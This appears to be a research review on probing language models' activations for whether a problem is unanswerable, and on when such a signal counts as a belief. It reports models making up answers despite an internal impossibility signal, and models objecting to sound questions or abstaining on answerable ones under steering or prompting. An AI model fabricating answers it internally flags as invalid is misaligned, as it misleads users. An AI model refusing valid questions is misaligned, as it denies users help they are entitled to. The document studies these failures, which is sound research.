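Both opening examples, cot(−540°) and `(1).startswith("1")`, come from categories where the direction does relatively badly. It does best where a single symbol can reveal the problem, such as a π inside a greatest common divisor. But it can't depend only on such symbols. A matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) is singular because 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0, which no single entry shows, yet the AUC for singular matrices was above 0.9 in three of the eight models. In three others it was below 0.62, little better than guessing.

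Du and Hu also tested whether the direction simply detects hard problems, which is also a concern for probes of whether a model needs a tool. The direction separated hard answerable problems from easy ones with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.96 for separating impossible problems from answerable ones. The signal also appears before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In six models without that training, the mean AUC on math was 0.977.

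When the researchers write that a model "knows" a problem is impossible, they mean only that a simple linear method can read the impossibility from the model's activations before the reply begins. They say explicitly that this doesn't mean the model will normally use the signal.

### Why the models answer anyway

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu reasoned that if models handled impossible problems through the same mechanism, the impossibility direction should nearly coincide with the refusal direction. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.087. Du and Hu conclude that models encode the impossibility but don't route it into the refusal mechanism they acquired in training.

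Whether the directions are at right angles depends partly on which activations are used. When Du and Hu compared the directions without first removing anything, the mean cosine was 0.240, and for one small model on Python problems it was 0.781. They attribute about 81% of this overlap to features such as topic and format. The refusal direction alone also separated impossible math prompts from answerable ones, with a mean AUC of 0.834.

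A more basic difficulty is that "undefined" is the correct answer to cot(−540°), so a model that gives it isn't refusing anything. Du and Hu sampled about 50 impossible prompts for each of four models in each of two subjects. The models acknowledged that the problem was invalid in 31% to 58% of replies, and none of the replies used standard refusal language such as "I cannot answer". A poor connection to the refusal mechanism therefore can't explain the failures, because the models don't appear to use that mechanism when they succeed either.

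Du and Hu also looked for this other route. They took only impossible prompts and subtracted the average activation where the model went on to answer from the average where it went on to acknowledge the problem. This behavior direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the refusal direction. Each behavior direction came from only about 50 prompts, so noise may have pushed these values toward zero.

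The positive cosine has a consequence that weakens the routing explanation. Let b₁ be the average activation for impossible prompts that the model acknowledged as invalid and b₀ the average for those it answered. The cosine between d and b₁ − b₀ is positive exactly when

d · b₁ > d · b₀

The impossibility signal was stronger, on average, when the model acknowledged the problem than when it answered. This held in all eight combinations of model and subject, though in three of them the margin of error for the difference includes zero. So some of the wrong answers may come from weak detection rather than from a failure to act on the signal. Du and Hu could check by computing the AUC using only the impossible prompts that the models answered. If it stayed near 0.94, failure to act on the signal would be the better explanation. If it fell to 0.7, the signal would often have been too weak for the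 models to act on.

The experiment also compares the model's answer with a probe's reading, rather than with the model's report of what it knows. Asking the model "Is cot(−540°) defined?" in a separate conversation would provide that report.

### Steering with the direction

To test whether the impossibility direction influences behavior, Du and Hu added it to the activations of four models replying to answerable prompts, and subtracted it when the models replied to impossible prompts they had previously acknowledged as invalid. They measured how often the responses changed, minus how often they changed with a random direction of the same strength.

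Each model was tested in both subjects, with the direction added and with it subtracted, for a total of 16 tests. At the best of four strengths, the direction changed behavior in ten tests by 33 to 52 percentage points more than the random direction did, and in the other six by 7 to 24 points more. Mistral-7B was the only model to exceed 30 points in all four of its tests.

When the researchers added the direction on answerable Python prompts, the effect on Mistral-7B rose from 2 points at the two lowest strengths to 12.5 and then 35 points at higher ones, as one would expect if the direction influences behavior. But some tests used few prompts, and the largest effect, 52 points, was 12 prompts out of 23. Strong steering also often turned replies into nonsense, though Du and Hu counted those replies as unchanged, so the nonsense couldn't inflate the effect.

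These tests made models reject valid problems or stop rejecting invalid ones. A more relevant test is whether adding the direction stops a model from answering impossible problems. Du and Hu tested this in a broader experiment, with 16 models and simpler automatic scoring. At the best steering strength, invented answers fell by an average of 13 points in math and 9 points in Python, compared with no steering. Adding the direction can therefore correct some mistakes, but far fewer than readers might expect from the headline figures. For questions whose answers were missing from an accompanying passage, the reduction was only 0.4 points.

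The labels are another source of uncertainty. A language model helped label the replies according to written rules, and the first author reviewed only uncertain cases. The labels for one of the four models had no second check. The results also depend heavily on the labeling rules. An earlier version of the analysis searched for keywords, so it could count an ordinary answer with an irrelevant warning about errors as recognizing an invalid problem. With those labels, the strong effects ranged from 42 to 100 points instead of 33 to 52.

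### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Some models reason in writing before they answer, and researchers can also check that reasoning for signs that the model recognized a question as unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five such models math problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition unrealistic. The prompt allowed "I don't know" and told the models not to add assumptions, so their failures to abstain can't be blamed on a required answer format.

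The table shows what happened on 284 of these problems. A model "never finished" if it was still reasoning after 10,000 tokens. The last column comes from a later experiment in which a probe monitored the reasoning.

| Model | Abstained | Made up an answer | Never finished | Abstained, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 73.9% |
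| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 78.2% |

To find out whether the models had noticed the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at natural breaks, such as the word "wait". At each break, they made the model give a final answer immediately and explain why the question was unanswerable. When interrupted, a model could correctly abstain on more than half of the problems it never finished, and on a smaller but notable share of those for which it eventually made up an answer.

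That is good evidence that models sometimes reach the right conclusion and then abandon it, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because a long chain of reasoning has many breaks and a model that abstained at one may have given a number at the rest. Liu and colleagues found that models abstained at fewer breaks, and with lower confidence, on problems where they finally failed than on those where they finally abstained. This agrees with Du and Hu's evidence from model activations that the signal is weaker when models go wrong.

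The request for an explanation also indicates to the model that the problem can't be answered, and a model might find the flaw only because of that hint. Agreeing with the prompt was not enough, though, because another language model judged whether the explanation identified the right flaw. Making the same request about answerable problems would show how readily the models invent flaws.

Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations from the reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. But by then the model may have written "the operation is not defined", so the probes may be detecting little more than that sentence. Comparing them with a classifier given only the written reasoning would show how much the activations add. Du and Hu avoid this problem by reading the activations before the model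 has written anything.

In the experiment in the last column, whenever the probe's reading was high enough, software inserted into the reasoning a warning that the question might lack information and an instruction to stop if it did. Abstention rose sharply, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by no more than 2.5 points. When the software used the model's own interim "I don't know" as the trigger instead of the probe, abstention was 4 to 32 points lower, but still higher than with no intervention. So the models could abstain when told to consider it, though the instruction gave them a strong hint that they hadn't had before.

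### What the words give away

A probe can appear to detect that a question is unanswerable when it is really detecting what kind of question it is. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this with five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, using SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. Probes trained on the models' activations from just before they answered had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier that used only the words in each question, ignoring their order and using no language model, had an AUC of 0.87.

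The word classifier does so well because SelfAware's two kinds of question come from different sources. Many unanswerable ones are philosophical, so a word like "meaning" might be enough to identify them. Wagner therefore repeated the test with CREPE, a set of questions that people had posted on the same Reddit forum on similar dates. Some of these questions contain a false assumption.

| Method | SelfAware | CREPE |
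|---|---|---|
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe of activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Classifier using the model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model about false premises | not reported | 0.43–0.67 |

With better-matched questions, the probes lost most of their apparent power but still did better than either the words or asking the models directly. The models therefore seem to have a usable internal signal, but it is moderate.

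Wagner also tested whether the probes were only detecting questions the model would get wrong. He trained them on unanswerable questions and ones the model had answered correctly, leaving out answerable questions it had got wrong. When he added those back, the probes still grouped them with answerable questions, separating them from unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. That suggests "has no answer" and "too hard for this model" are different signals. But the test used SelfAware, so the difference in wording could produce the same result.

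Asking a model directly about false assumptions can also make it object to sound questions. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it objected to 74% of questions that contained one, but also to 57% of sound questions. In one case it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones. Liu and colleagues' request for an explanation carries the same risk, because it also suggests that the question has a flaw.

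When Wagner told Llama to look for false assumptions only in the 35% of questions that a probe rated most suspect, it objected to 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones. When the 35% were chosen at random, the figures were 26% and 20%. The activations evidently contained information about the questions that the model didn't use when given the instruction alone.

Du and Hu's pairs are much better matched than the questions in SelfAware, so the figure of 0.87 doesn't apply to them. But Du and Hu don't report how well a classifier would do using only the words and symbols in their prompts. It would probably classify gcd(6, π) easily, but not C(3, 10) if the partner prompt used the same two numbers. The test prompts also came from the same categories as the prompts used to find the direction, so learning a separate clue for each category could raise the score. A stricter check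 would leave out a whole category, such as trigonometry, when finding the direction and then test on it.

### When a signal counts as latent knowledge

So far, "latent knowledge" has meant any information that can be read from a model's activations. Those activations contain the words of the question, so any property that can be inferred from the words can usually be read from the activations too, even if the model never uses it. Researchers who want to say that a model believes something therefore need a stricter standard.

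In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method for finding latent knowledge. They wanted to find out what a model takes to be true without telling the probe any right answers. They turned each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe assigned each a probability of being true, p₁ and p₀. They trained it to minimize

(p₁ + p₀ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₀)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second is small when one of the probabilities is near 0, so it stops the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. A probe that tracks the truth satisfies both conditions.

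But countless other probes meet these conditions too. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can meet them perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". A probe could give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 after "banana" and 0 after "shed", and the "no" statement the opposite. Its two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one would always be 0, so its penalty would be zero, even though they had nothing to do with truth. When the researchers added these words to movie reviews, the method often produced a probe that detected the added word instead of whether the review was positive.

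Du and Hu avoid this failure by giving their method labels that mark which prompts are impossible. They needed the labels, because the best of four methods they tried without them on the same activations reached an AUC of 0.675. But a method with labels can still pick up on a property that happens to correlate with them, such as a visible zero in a division problem.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal signal as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because they doubt that its behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs. For example, offering a language model a bet reveals little about its beliefs when it can't receive the money and may not care about it. A signal can meet each requirement to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more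 useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind signals for whether statements in general are true, but the requirements can also be applied to Du and Hu's direction, which covers only the claim that a problem has no answer.

### Accuracy and coherence

Accuracy means that the signal is usually right about questions with settled answers that the model could be expected to know. Du and Hu's direction does well overall, with a mean AUC of 0.939, but less well on trigonometry and missing Python operations. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs are meant to help explain a model's success. If that success depends partly on representing the world correctly, a signal that is often wrong can't help explain it.

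They also show why accuracy isn't enough. An earlier probe for distinguishing true statements from false ones was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

Coherence requires the signal to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and to behave logically when statements are negated or combined. Du and Hu varied how their prompts opened, using phrases such as "Compute" and "What is", but they don't report whether rewording a single problem changes its score. The category results give some reason to think it might. Computing cot(−540°) means dividing by zero, just as 84 ÷ 0 does, yet the direction separates prompts almost perfectly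 when the zero is visible and much less well when it is hidden inside a trigonometric function. A coherent signal should give cot(−540°) and cos(−540°) ÷ sin(−540°) nearly the same score.

The question "Is 84 ÷ 0 defined?" would make another good test, because it contains an impossible expression but has an answer ("no"). If the direction means "this question has no answer", the score should be low. A high score would suggest that the direction detects impossible expressions, whatever the question asks about them.

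### Uniformity

Uniformity means that the same signal works across different subjects. Without it, someone who has tested a probe on division problems has no reason to trust it on anything else. Du and Hu's directions carry over fairly well between math and Python. When the direction came from the other subject, the AUC was 0.080 lower on average and 0.207 lower in the worst case. But the two subjects are closely related, since the Python problems include dividing by zero and taking the square root of a negative number.

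The results are mixed on less similar kinds of question. In eight models, the math direction had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.98 on word problems with missing information and 0.59 to 0.90 on questions with false premises. Wagner's SelfAware probes showed the same limit, with scores dropping from at least 0.97 to between 0.65 and 0.70 when he applied them to CREPE.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, got more consistent results for one type of question. They gave two models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. A direction taken from one dataset caught an average of 7.4% fewer unanswerable questions when applied to three others, while a trained classifier caught 30.2% fewer. The direction's scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions in each dataset, but the best cutoff varied, so an observer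 would have to set a new one for each dataset.

These results are consistent with several related signals for different kinds of unanswerable question. Du and Hu argue against a single general signal and warn against treating an undefined expression, a missing fact and a false premise as the same thing.

### Use

Herrmann and Levinstein's last requirement is that the model tends to use the signal as it would use a belief when producing its output. Du and Hu's steering experiments show that their direction can influence what at least four models write. They also checked whether the direction simply makes models produce refusal phrases. In 47 of the 48 settings where they could measure this, the effect was at most 5 points. But this check doesn't rule out that the direction favors words such as "undefined" and "TypeError".

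Lavi and colleagues chose their direction because adding it made the models more likely to start writing the word "unanswerable". At full strength, it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. A false belief that the passage lacks the answer would have this effect, but so would a push toward saying "unanswerable" regardless of what the model had found there.

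An experimenter trying to tell a belief from a push toward certain words needs a task where the belief should lead to different words. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone going out in the rain. If an experimenter reverses the model's internal signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should stop recommending an umbrella, even though nobody asked whether umbrellas work. An experimenter could test Du and Hu's direction by asking a model to build a larger program around the line `(1).startswith("1")`, a task that doesn't require the model to say that anything is invalid. If adding the direction makes the model repair the line or add code to handle the error, the direction is working more like a belief. If it only makes the model write "TypeError" more often, it is probably closer to a push toward certain words.

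The requirement of use also limits how often a model can be said to believe that a problem is impossible and answer it anyway. If the signal never affected what the model did, there would be no belief for the answer to contradict. The four models in Du and Hu's sample acknowledged that about half of the impossible problems were impossible, so they may meet the requirement in part. But the less often the signal affects a model's answers, the weaker the grounds for saying that the model believed a problem had no answer.
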